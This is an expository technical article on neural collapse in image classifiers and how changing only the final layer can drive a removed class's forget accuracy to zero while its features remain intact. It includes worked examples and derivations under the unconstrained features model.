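# Neural collapse, class-mean classifiers and how the final layer alone can change forget accuracy

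## What are features, the final layer and forget accuracy?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as airplane, cat or truck. Nearly all of its layers turn the picture into a vector of numbers, called the features. The final layer, which is much simpler, computes one score per class from the features, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of some training data from a network already trained on it. In image classification, the data to remove is often a whole class.

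Changing only the final layer can remove a class from a network's answers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. It classified 93.98% of the test pictures correctly. They then froze everything except the final layer and continued training that layer with one class left out. Averaged over ten runs, each leaving out a different class, accuracy on the missing class fell to 0.00%, while accuracy on the other nine fell only slightly, to 93.20%. The features for any given picture stayed exactly the same. Anyone with a copy of the old final layer could put it back and restore the original 93.98% accuracy.

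### The network in two parts

Write $x$ for a picture, $K$ for the number of classes and $h(x)$ for the features, a vector of $d$ numbers. The whole network is then

$$f(x) = W h(x) + b.$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of $d$ weights for each class, and $b$ holds one number per class, the bias. The score of class $k$, which the field calls its logit, is

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight row of class $k$. The dot product equals the length of $w_k$ times the length of $h(x)$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so a class gets a high score when the features point the same way as its row. The bias does not depend on the picture at all. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, describe it as a baseline preference for or against a class.

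In a ResNet-18, $d$ is 512, so with ten classes the final layer has 5,120 weights and ten biases. The whole network has about 11 million parameters, so the opening experiment changed roughly one in two thousand of them.

Training needs probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

Suppose three classes have logits 5, 2 and 1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The softmax also keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class is the same with or without it.

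The cross-entropy loss for one training picture is $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 4.07 if the third is. Its slope with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the correct class and $p_k$ otherwise. Each step of gradient descent therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the rest, and the steps are largest when the network gives the correct class little probability.

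The loss usually also includes weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Gao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0005. The penalty matters for the theory because it ensures that a best $W$ exists. Without it, once the final layer classified every training picture correctly, multiplying $W$ and $b$ by larger and larger constants would always lower the cross-entropy further.

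Much of what follows concerns averages of features. The class mean $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of the $N_k$ training pictures in class $k$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average of the class means:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} h(x_{i,k}), \qquad \mu_G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k.$$

$\mu_G$ gives a class of fifty pictures the same weight as a class of five thousand, so it differs from the plain average over the whole training set unless all classes have the same number of pictures. The centred class mean, $\mu_k - \mu_G$, gives the direction in which class $k$ differs from the average. Late in training, the features of each class cluster around their mean and the row $w_k$ turns towards the centred mean, a pattern researchers call neural collapse.

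### Removing a class

Class unlearning starts with a trained network, called the original model, and splits its training data into two sets. The forget set holds every training picture of the class or classes to be removed, and the retain set holds the rest. An unlearning method uses the original model and one or both sets to produce a new model. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes class unlearning from random data forgetting, where the forget set consists of individual pictures drawn from all classes.

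Authors most often give privacy as the reason for unlearning. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand that a company delete their data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that deleting the files may not be enough, since a model trained on them may have memorised them. One person's request can mean deleting a whole class in face recognition, where each class is a person. Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) open *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* with the example of a company that has to remove one user's face from such a system.

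Other requests have nothing to do with privacy. Some training data may be out of date, mislabeled or planted by an attacker. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) studies the mislabeled case. Other requests concern harmful content. For example, Fan and colleagues also apply their method to image generators to stop them from producing nudity.

What counts as success depends on the purpose of unlearning. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, argue that someone removing a harmful bias wants the model to be wrong on the forget set as often as possible. For someone protecting privacy, the error on the forget set should be only as high as it would be for a model that had never seen those pictures. Conspicuously high error reveals that the pictures were once in the training data, and an attacker can look for this sign (a membership inference attack).

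Papers mostly report two percentages, forget accuracy and retain accuracy. Forget accuracy is the share of pictures from the removed classes that the new model still assigns to the correct class. Retain accuracy is the same share for the classes to be kept. Both are usually measured on test pictures, which the network did not train on, though the forget and retain sets are training data. Fan and colleagues instead report "unlearning accuracy", which is one minus the accuracy on the forget set, so a high unlearning accuracy corresponds to a low forget accuracy.

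Unlearning methods are usually compared with the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so the removed pictures cannot have influenced it. Retraining a large network for every deletion request is slow and expensive, and nearly all unlearning methods aim to get close to the retrained reference with much less computation.

In class unlearning, the retrained reference has a forget accuracy of essentially zero because its training data had no pictures with the removed label. But a network retrained without fifty scattered photographs of cats will still recognise most of them, because it learned about cats from the other photographs. Zero is therefore a sensible target for forget accuracy only when a whole class is removed.

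Zero forget accuracy is also very easy to reach. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) note in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that one can delete the class's output unit, meaning its weight row and bias. This reduces forget accuracy to zero and leaves every earlier layer unchanged. The worry goes back at least to Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), who warned in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* that the effects of forgotten data can disappear from a network's output while still being detectable in its weights.

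### Testing the features instead of the output

Forget accuracy depends on both the features and the final layer, so a drop could come from a change in either. Two tests leave out the network's own final layer and measure how well the features alone still support classification.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They froze a network, took the features at some layer, and trained a new linear classifier on them with the cross-entropy loss. Like a final layer, the probe is a matrix and a bias followed by a softmax, but training it does not change the network. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

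To test class unlearning, the researcher freezes the unlearned model and computes features for labelled training pictures of all classes, including the removed one. The researcher then trains a new linear classifier to predict the original labels from these features and measures its accuracy on test pictures of the removed class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes high accuracy as a sign that the class "remains linearly separable" in the features, meaning that some final layer could still identify it even if the current one does not.

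The model in the opening experiment has the same features as the original model. The original final layer is a linear classifier that gets about 94% of the missing class right on those features, so a well-trained probe should get close to 94% too. The result also depends on the probe's training settings, because a probe that stops training too early will understate what the features contain. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), for example, trains its probe for ten epochs (passes through the data) at a fixed learning rate.

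A probe can also overstate how much a model has retained, because the probe itself learns from labelled pictures of the class that the model is supposed to have lost. Features learned without any pictures of trucks may still tell trucks from cats, because the network learned about wheels and metal from cars. Even a network that has never seen the class should therefore get a probe score well above zero. That is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare the probe score with those of several retrained models, each started from a different random seed, and not with zero.

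Nearest-class-mean accuracy, the second test, involves no training. One averages the model's current features for each class, again with the removed class included, and assigns each test picture to the class with the closest mean:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert h(x) - \mu_k \rVert.$$

Gao and colleagues call this the nearest class center (NCC) rule. Like the probe, it needs labelled pictures of the removed class and doesn't use $W$ or $b$, but it is stricter about the shape of the class. If a class's features form a long thin streak on one side of a flat boundary, a probe can separate them perfectly. The far end of the streak may still be closer to a neighbour's mean than to its own, and NCC would misclassify the pictures there. High NCC accuracy therefore indicates that the pictures of a class still gather around their own centre, which high probe accuracy doesn't require.

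### The methods that recur

The same handful of unlearning methods appears in most of the experiments:

- Retain-only fine-tuning continues to train the original model on the retain set and never shows it the forget set.
- NegGrad+ trains on both sets, lowering the loss on the retain set and raising it on the forget set by reversing the sign of the gradient there.
- Random labels gives each picture in the forget set a wrong label, drawn at random, and fine-tunes on the result.
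- SalUn, by Fan and colleagues, usually works like random labels but updates only the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive, by default half of them.
- SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original model to match the original's output probabilities on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set.
- UNSIR, by Tarun and colleagues, creates noise images that maximise the model's loss for the class, trains briefly on these together with some retained pictures to damage the class, and then repairs the model on retained pictures alone.
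- SVD projection, by Kodge, Saha and Roy (2024), in *Deep Unlearning*, uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to locate directions in each layer's activations that are specific to the class, and edits the weights to suppress them without any gradient steps.

As designed, all seven methods may change any layer of the network. Gao and colleagues' opening experiment used retain-only fine-tuning that updated only $W$ and $b$, and one can restrict the other methods in the same way. SVD projection is the only one that works directly on the activations inside the network. The other six update the weights to improve a loss that depends only on the network's outputs, so a lower score has the same effect on the loss whether it comes from new features, a new weight row or a lower bias.

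## What happens to features and final-layer weights late in training?

Every unlearning method starts from a trained network. People usually keep training an image classifier well after it classifies every training image correctly, and this extra training rearranges both the features and the rows of the final layer's weight matrix.

Training can continue after the training error reaches zero because the loss is still above zero. A picture counts as correct when its own class has the highest logit, even if the softmax gives that class a probability of only 0.4. The cross-entropy loss for that picture is still 0.92, so gradient descent keeps changing the network. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) calls the period after the training error first reaches zero the terminal phase of training. In practice, the paper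 counts this phase from the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for the largest dataset, because a few mislabelled pictures can keep a network from ever reaching 100%.

### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, ranging from MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes) to ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). The other five were FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. If a dataset's classes differed in size, the researchers left out images until the classes were equal in size.

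Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. It used the cross-entropy loss, weight decay, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of images.

Papyan and colleagues tracked the class means, the scatter of features around them, and the weight rows of the final layer during training. Across the 21 combinations of network and dataset, these moved towards the same arrangement. They called this arrangement neural collapse and described it by four properties, NC1 to NC4.

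### Tight classes

Under NC1, the features of all the training pictures in a class move towards a single point, their class mean:

$$\lVert h(x_{i,k}) - \mu_k \rVert \to 0.$$

The raw distance would be a poor measure of this. Doubling every feature vector would double it, though the classes would overlap exactly as much as before. Papyan and colleagues therefore compared the variation within classes with the variation between them. Write $m_k = \mu_k - \mu_G$ for the centred class mean. With equally large classes of $n$ pictures, the two kinds of variation are

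$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h(x_{i,k})-\mu_k\big)\big(h(x_{i,k})-\mu_k\big)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k m_k^\top,$$

and the measure is

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which is needed because $\Sigma_B$ has no inverse. The $K$ class means can differ from their average in at most $K-1$ directions, so $\Sigma_B$ is zero in all the others. In each direction where the means differ, the formula divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance, and the trace adds up these ratios. A value near zero means the scatter inside each class is tiny compared with the gaps between classes.

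### Evenly spread means

NC1 alone would allow the class means to sit anywhere, with cats close to dogs and both far from trucks. Under NC2 they spread out evenly. All the centred means approach the same length, and every pair approaches the same angle:

$$\lVert m_j \rVert - \lVert m_k \rVert \to 0, \qquad \cos(m_j, m_k) \to -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad \text{for } j \neq k.$$

Vectors arranged like this form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. "Equiangular" means that the angle between every pair of vectors is the same. The vectors point to the corners of a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for more. "Tight frame" means that the vectors cover every direction of the space they span equally well.

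The value $-1/(K-1)$ is the lowest cosine that all pairs can share. If $u_1, \dots, u_K$ have length 1, the squared length of their sum is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{k} u_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + \sum_{j \neq k} \cos(u_j, u_k).$$

The left side cannot be negative and the sum on the right has $K(K-1)$ terms, so the average cosine cannot fall below $-1/(K-1)$. When every pair of centred means has this cosine, the angle between them is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for a hundred. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) point out in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* that the centred means end up nearly perpendicular when there are many classes. The arrangement needs at least $K-1$ dimensions, so ten classes need nine, far fewer than the 512 features of a ResNet-18.

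Papyan and colleagues measured lengths and angles separately. For lengths, they divided the standard deviation of $\lVert m_k \rVert$ across classes by its average. For angles, they averaged the gap between each cosine and its target:

$$\operatorname{avg}_{j \neq k}\left|\cos(m_j, m_k) + \frac{1}{K-1}\right|.$$

Four classes in three dimensions make an example small enough to check by hand. Let the class means be

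$$\mu_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(1,1,1), \quad \mu_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(1,-1,-1), \quad \mu_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(-1,1,-1), \quad \mu_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(-1,-1,1).$$

Each of the four class means has length 1. In every coordinate two of them are positive and two are negative, so they sum to zero. The global mean is therefore zero, and centring leaves the class means unchanged. Any two of the vectors agree in sign in one coordinate and differ in the other two, so their dot product is $(1-1-1)/3 = -1/3$. Since both have length 1, this is also their cosine, and it equals $-1/(K-1)$ for $K = 4$. The four points are alternate corners of a cube and form a regular tetrahedron. The angle between any two of them, seen from the centre, is 109.5 degrees.

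### Weights that point at the means

NC3 brings in the final layer. Each weight row turns towards the centred mean of its own class:

$$\frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k \rVert} - \frac{m_k}{\lVert m_k \rVert} \to 0.$$

The network's design does not require this alignment, which researchers also call self-duality. The weights in $W$ are separate from the parameters that produce the features, and in a ResNet-18 each row of $W$ could point in any direction in 512 dimensions.

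The length of the difference above is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the row and the mean. It is 0 when the two point the same way, about 1.41 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Gao and colleagues computed it for each class so they could compare a forgotten class with the ones the model keeps. Papyan and colleagues instead computed one distance for the whole layer. They put the centred means into a matrix $M$ with one row per class, scaled $W$ and $M$ to the same overall size, and subtracted one from the other.

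In the example, set each weight row equal to its class mean and the biases to zero. A picture of class 1 whose features have fully collapsed has $h = \mu_1$, and its logits are

$$W\mu_1 = \left(1, -\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

The other classes give the same pattern, with a logit of 1 for the right class and $-1/3$ for each wrong one. The softmax turns these logits into a probability of 0.56 for the right class, and the loss is 0.58. If all the weight rows become three times as long, with no change in any angle, the logits become 3 and $-1$, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. The loss can therefore keep falling after the geometry has settled, as the weights or the features get longer.

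The four logits sum to zero. This follows from NC2 and NC3 together. The centred means always sum to zero, and the weight rows are those means times one common factor, so the rows sum to zero too. Apart from the biases, a collapsed final layer can therefore raise one class's score only if the scores of others fall. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the sum of the weight rows as a quick test. If it does not shrink to zero during training, the network cannot be heading for full collapse.

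### Decisions by the nearest mean

Under NC4, the final layer comes to make the same decisions as the nearest-class-mean rule:

$$\arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot h + b_k) \;\to\; \arg\min_k \lVert h - \mu_k \rVert.$$

In the four-class example, expanding the squared distance is enough to see why:

$$\lVert h - \mu_k \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_k \cdot h + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the class means have equal length. Only the middle term differs between classes, so the distance is smallest for the class with the largest $\mu_k \cdot h$, which is the logit when $w_k = \mu_k$ and there is no bias.

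The two rules agree even for features that have not collapsed. Take $h = (0.9, 0.3, -0.2)$, which is not close to any of the four means. The logits are 0.58, 0.46, $-0.23$ and $-0.81$, and the squared distances are 0.79, 1.02, 2.40 and 3.56. Both rules choose class 1 and rank the other three classes in the same order.

In a real network the global mean $\mu_G$ is usually far from zero, and the biases have to compensate for it. Han and colleagues worked out how for networks trained with squared error (MSE), which is easier to analyse than cross-entropy. They found that the best possible biases have the same effect as subtracting $\mu_G$ from every feature vector before multiplying it by $W$.

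Papyan and colleagues measured NC4 as the share of test pictures on which the two rules disagree, using the class means of the training pictures, and found that this share fell towards zero. NC4 is the weakest evidence of collapse among the four properties. Zhao and colleagues found that the rules agree whenever training accuracy is close to 100%, whether or not the other three properties have developed. Papyan and colleagues also proved, under added assumptions, that NC1 and NC2 lead to NC3 and NC4.

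### How far the measures fall

The 2020 paper plots its measurements over training time. The best source for numbers is Zhao and colleagues, who followed its set-up with a ResNet9, a smaller relative of the ResNet-18, on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. With SGD, the NC1 measure fell by 99.3% from its value before training, to 0.05. A combined measure of how far the class means were from a simplex ETF fell by 63.0%, to 0.29, and the distance between the scaled $W$ and $M$ fell by 75.1%, to 0.35.

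An NC1 value of 0.05 with ten classes means that the nine ratios of within-class to between-class variance add up to 0.5. Averaged across directions, the variance within classes was about 6% of the variance between them. Before training, it was roughly eight times as large. The NC3 distance started at about 1.41, the value for unrelated directions, as expected from random weights. At a distance of 0.35, the overall cosine between weights and means was about 0.94. Zhao and colleagues found the closest alignment in an SGD run with much stronger weight decay than is common, where the distance was 0.13 and the cosine about 0.99.

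Collapse is better treated as a matter of degree. None of these values is zero, and longer training would not bring them exactly there. Han and colleagues observed that some scatter within classes always remained in their networks. The measures also have different scales, so there is no agreed value below which a network counts as collapsed. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each measure with its value at the start of training and with the lowest value in any of their runs.

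*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the properties of neural collapse begin to appear before the terminal phase of training and develop further during it. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that collapse began when the average length of the feature vectors reached a threshold that depended on the network and the dataset. Changing the weight decay or the depth of the network changed when collapse began but barely affected the threshold.

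In the squared-error networks of Han and colleagues, the part of the loss that depends on the arrangement of the class means shrank fastest. The means spread out early, and the features then tightened around them for most of the remaining training, so the numbering from NC1 to NC4 doesn't give the order in time. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that, also with squared error, the training loss and the scatter within classes settle on different time scales. A network can therefore fit its training data well before its classes become tight.

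NC1 to NC3 describe training images, and the pattern is much less clear on test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) shows that the test features of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 do not collapse.

### Why cross-entropy favours even spacing

Cross-entropy contains no term for angles or for distances between classes. The geometry comes from the way its gradient moves features and weight rows. For a picture of class $y$, gradient descent would move the features in the direction

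$$w_y - \sum_{k} p_k w_k = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(w_y - w_k).$$

This pulls the features towards the row of their own class and pushes them away from every other row, in proportion to the probability that the network wrongly gives to that row's class. Features and weight rows enter the logits symmetrically, so the features of class $k$ similarly attract $w_k$, and the features of other classes repel it. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) notes that this attraction-repulsion interpretation is common in the literature on neural collapse.

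Classes become tight because the loss is curved, so raising a picture's correct logit lowers its loss by less than an equal drop would raise it. In the four-class example with weight rows of length 3, two pictures of class 1 that both have features $\mu_1$ each have a loss of 0.05. If one has features $0.5\mu_1$ and the other $1.5\mu_1$, their average is still $\mu_1$, but their losses are 0.34 and 0.01, which average to 0.17. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022), a review of the theory, reports the general result that replacing a network's outputs for a class with their average never raises the expected cross-entropy loss.

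The classes become evenly spaced for a similar reason. The softmax uses exponentials, so the wrong class with the highest logit contributes most to the loss, and training pushes features away from that class most strongly. If two classes are closer together than the rest, separating them lowers the loss more than bringing a distant pair slightly closer raises it. This continues until all pairs are equally far apart.

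A comparison makes the size of the effect clear. Replace the tetrahedron by a square, with the four means at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(-1,0,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$. They still have length 1 and sum to zero, and their average cosine is still $-1/3$. But each mean now has two neighbours at right angles and one class directly opposite. If the weight rows point at the means in both arrangements, the loss per picture is:

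| Length of weight rows | Tetrahedron | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.00009 |

The square is 8% worse with short weight rows and almost 19 times worse with long ones. The opposite class is very far away, but this barely reduces the loss, which comes from the two neighbours. The nearest pair matters more as the weights grow longer, which is one reason to expect the pattern to sharpen late in training.

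Papyan and colleagues offered a different rationale, from communication theory. They treated each class mean as a signal that reaches the final layer with random noise added, and asked which set of signals of limited strength a receiver would confuse least often. When the noise is small, nearly all confusions are between the two closest signals, so the best set keeps its closest pair as far apart as possible. This set is again the simplex ETF. In the example, neighbours are 1.63 apart on the tetrahedron and 1.41 apart on the square.

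Once the means are evenly spread, they determine the direction of the weight rows. The features of class $k$ pull $w_k$ towards them, and those of the other classes push it away with equal strength, so the net force points from the average of the other classes towards $\mu_k$, which is the direction of $m_k$. The strengths are equal only if every class has the same number of pictures. If one class had ten times as many as the rest, its features would pull and push ten times as often, and there would be no reason to expect equal angles.

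Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, confirm this end point for a simplified problem. They give each class one feature vector and one weight row, fix all lengths at 1, and leave out the biases. If there are at least $K-1$ dimensions, the loss is lowest exactly when the feature vectors form a simplex ETF and each weight row equals its feature vector. Because the lengths are fixed, a minimum exists without weight decay. They also optimize the feature vectors directly, whereas a real network computes them from images.

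## Under what conditions do class means and weights align?

Lu and Steinerberger's proof fixes the length of every vector in advance and gives each class a single feature vector. In real training, the lengths can change, each class has thousands of images, and weight decay penalizes large weights. To account for these differences, theorists mostly use a simplified model of training called the unconstrained features model, in which they can work out exactly when weights and class means align.

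### A model without the earlier layers

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, removed every layer before the final one and let training choose the feature vectors directly. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, use this version for cross-entropy:

$$\min_{W,H,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(W h_{k,i} + b,\, k) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2.$$

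Here $h_{k,i}$ is the feature vector of picture $i$ in class $k$, and $H$ is the matrix with these $N = Kn$ vectors as its columns. The function $\ell$ is the loss for a picture whose correct class is $k$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

The formula does not include the pictures, so the model can place two nearly identical photographs far apart in feature space with no added penalty. A real network cannot easily do this because it has to compute features from pixels. The model also has no test pictures, so it cannot explain how well a network handles new ones. Its weight decay shrinks the features directly, while real weight decay shrinks the weights that produce them.

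Zhu and colleagues argue that the simplification is reasonable because large networks can fit almost any features, and because weight decay in the earlier layers also limits how long the features can get. To test the first point, they replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. Networks that were wide enough still fitted the labels, and their features still collapsed. To test the second, they trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty on the features instead of the usual penalty on the earlier layers. The collapse was similar, and so was the test accuracy, at 77.92% against 78.42% on CIFAR-10 (without data augmentation) and 99.57% against 99.60% on MNIST.

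*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) summarises two further objections that critics raise to the free-features model. Gradient descent on free features follows a different path from gradient descent on a whole network. The best solutions may also differ, because how large a network's weights must be to produce given features depends on the training images. Theorems about the model therefore need separate support before anyone applies them to real networks.

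### The balance condition

Training can converge only to a critical point, where the slope of the objective is zero in every direction. At every such point of the model, the weights and features satisfy a simple equation.

Let $G$ be the $K \times N$ matrix of slopes of the average loss with respect to the logits. The logits are $WH$ plus the bias, so by the chain rule the slope with respect to $W$ is $GH^\top$ and the slope with respect to $H$ is $W^\top G$. Adding the slopes of the penalties and setting both totals to zero gives

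$$G H^\top + \lambda_W W = 0, \qquad W^\top G + \lambda_H H = 0.$$

Multiply the first equation by $W^\top$ from the left and the second by $H^\top$ from the right:

$$W^\top G H^\top = -\lambda_W W^\top W, \qquad W^\top G H^\top = -\lambda_H H H^\top.$$

The left sides are the same, so the right sides must be equal:

$$\lambda_W W^\top W = \lambda_H H H^\top.$$

Nothing here depends on which loss one uses, how many classes there are or how large they are.

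To see what the equation means, pick any direction $u$ in the feature space and measure how far the weight rows and the features extend along it:

$$\lambda_W \sum_{k} (w_k \cdot u)^2 = \lambda_H \sum_{k,i} (h_{k,i} \cdot u)^2.$$

If the weight rows have large components along $u$, so do the features. If $u$ is perpendicular to every weight row, the left side of the equation is zero, so no feature vector can have a component along $u$. With ten classes and 512-dimensional features, all the feature vectors must therefore lie in a subspace of at most ten dimensions.

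This aligns the two sets of vectors only as wholes and doesn't match each class with its own row. In the tetrahedron example, with one picture per class, equal penalties and $w_k = \mu_k$, suppose we swap the features of classes 1 and 2, and those of classes 3 and 4. The set of feature vectors is unchanged, so the balance equation still holds, but the final layer now gets every picture wrong. This arrangement is not a critical point, because the gradient of the loss is nonzero there. Balance is necessary for a critical point but not sufficient. A simpler balanced example is $W = 0$, $H = 0$ and $b = 0$, which is a critical point when the classes are the same size.

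### From balance to the simplex

Matching each class with its own row requires using the loss. Zhu and colleagues do this with a chain of lower bounds, each of which the loss can reach only if the vectors are arranged in a particular way. A slightly shortened version follows.

For a picture of class $k$, let $m$ be the correct logit minus the average of the $K-1$ wrong logits. Because the exponential function is convex, the cross-entropy loss for the picture is at least

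$$\log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-m}\big),$$

and it equals this value only if all the wrong logits are the same. The expression is also convex in $m$. The average loss over all pictures is therefore at least the value at the average gap $\bar m$, with equality only if every picture has the same gap.

So a low loss requires a large $\bar m$. If the classes are equally large, the biases cancel out of the average, which leaves

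$$\bar m = \frac{K}{(K-1)N}\sum_{k,i} h_{k,i}\cdot(w_k - \bar w),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight row. Suppose the total sizes $\lVert W \rVert$ and $\lVert H \rVert$ are given. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\bar m$ is then largest when $\bar w = 0$ and every feature vector is the same positive multiple of its own class's row.

This one step produces two of the four properties of neural collapse. All pictures of class $k$ have the same features, which is NC1, and those features point along $w_k$, which is NC3. The balance condition supplies the multiple:

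$$h_{k,i} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H n}}\; w_k.$$

Even spacing follows from the earlier conditions for equality. Equal wrong logits and equal gaps make all the biases equal, give all the rows of $W$ the same length, and give every pair of rows the same dot product. Since the rows also sum to zero, the cosine between any two of them is $-1/(K-1)$, the lowest value that all pairs can share. The rows therefore form a simplex ETF, and so do the class means. With at least $K-1$ dimensions, this arrangement exists for any total size of $W$ and $H$, so no other arrangement can be a global minimum.

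The remaining unknown is how long the vectors are, and here weight decay decides. Minimising the objective over the length gives a formula for the total probability that the best solution leaves to the wrong classes:

$$(K-1)\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}.$$

With ten classes of 5,000 pictures each, $\lambda_W = 0.01$ and $\lambda_H = 0.00001$, the correct class gets a probability of 0.80 and the other classes share the remaining 0.20. Weaker penalties bring the correct class's probability closer to 1. If both penalties are ten times stronger, the best solution is $W = 0$ and $H = 0$, and every class gets a probability of 0.1. Weight decay therefore favours alignment only when it is weak enough for the network to learn.

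Apart from this degenerate case, Zhu and colleagues' first theorem covers every global minimum of the cross-entropy model with weight decay, classes of equal size and $d \geq K$. Earlier proofs for cross-entropy put hard limits on the lengths and left out the bias term.

### Can gradient descent find the minimum?

Zhu and colleagues' second theorem shows that when $d > K$, every local minimum of the model's loss is global, so training has no other minima to get stuck in. Every other critical point is a strict saddle, meaning that the loss surface curves downwards in at least one direction.

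The all-zero point is an example. Changing $W$ alone while $H$ is zero leaves the logits unchanged and increases the penalty. But if $W$ and $H$ both move a small distance $\varepsilon$ in matching directions, the logits change and the penalty grows, both in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. With moderate weight decay, the loss falls faster than the penalty rises, so their sum decreases.

Earlier work on optimisation showed that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles. In the model, gradient descent therefore ends at the collapsed arrangement, though the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The proof needs $d > K$ because it uses a descent direction perpendicular to all $K$ weight rows. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that $d = K$ is enough.

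Their experiments with real networks fit the theory quite well. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 collapsed with SGD, Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight) and L-BFGS (which estimates curvature). It also collapsed when they reduced the number of features to the number of classes. They then kept $W$ fixed as a simplex ETF throughout training. The features collapsed around the fixed rows, and the networks were as accurate as those with a learned final layer. Alignment evidently doesn't require the weights to move towards the class means, since the features can move towards the weights instead.

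### Squared error

Similar results hold for squared error, which penalises the distance between the logits and a target vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Mixon and colleagues followed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a restricted set of starting points. The main directions of $W$ stay fixed, while its non-zero singular values (the amounts by which it stretches those directions) all approach the same number. If the rows of $W$ sum to zero and it has $K-1$ equal non-zero singular values, the rows form a simplex ETF.

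Han and colleagues also proved that gradient flow converges to collapsed solutions. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, showed that the squared-error model, like the cross-entropy model, has no bad local minima. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, credit Tirer and Bruna (2022) with an extension to models that have several linear layers or include a ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

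The bias matters more with squared error. If the final layer has no bias, the best weight rows are perpendicular to each other instead of forming a simplex ETF, and they line up with the raw class means. Subtracting the global mean from perpendicular vectors of equal length turns them into a simplex ETF, so NC2 still holds for the centred means. NC3 holds only roughly, because the cosine between each row and its centred mean is $\sqrt{1-1/K}$, which is 0.95 for ten classes and 0.9995 for a thousand.

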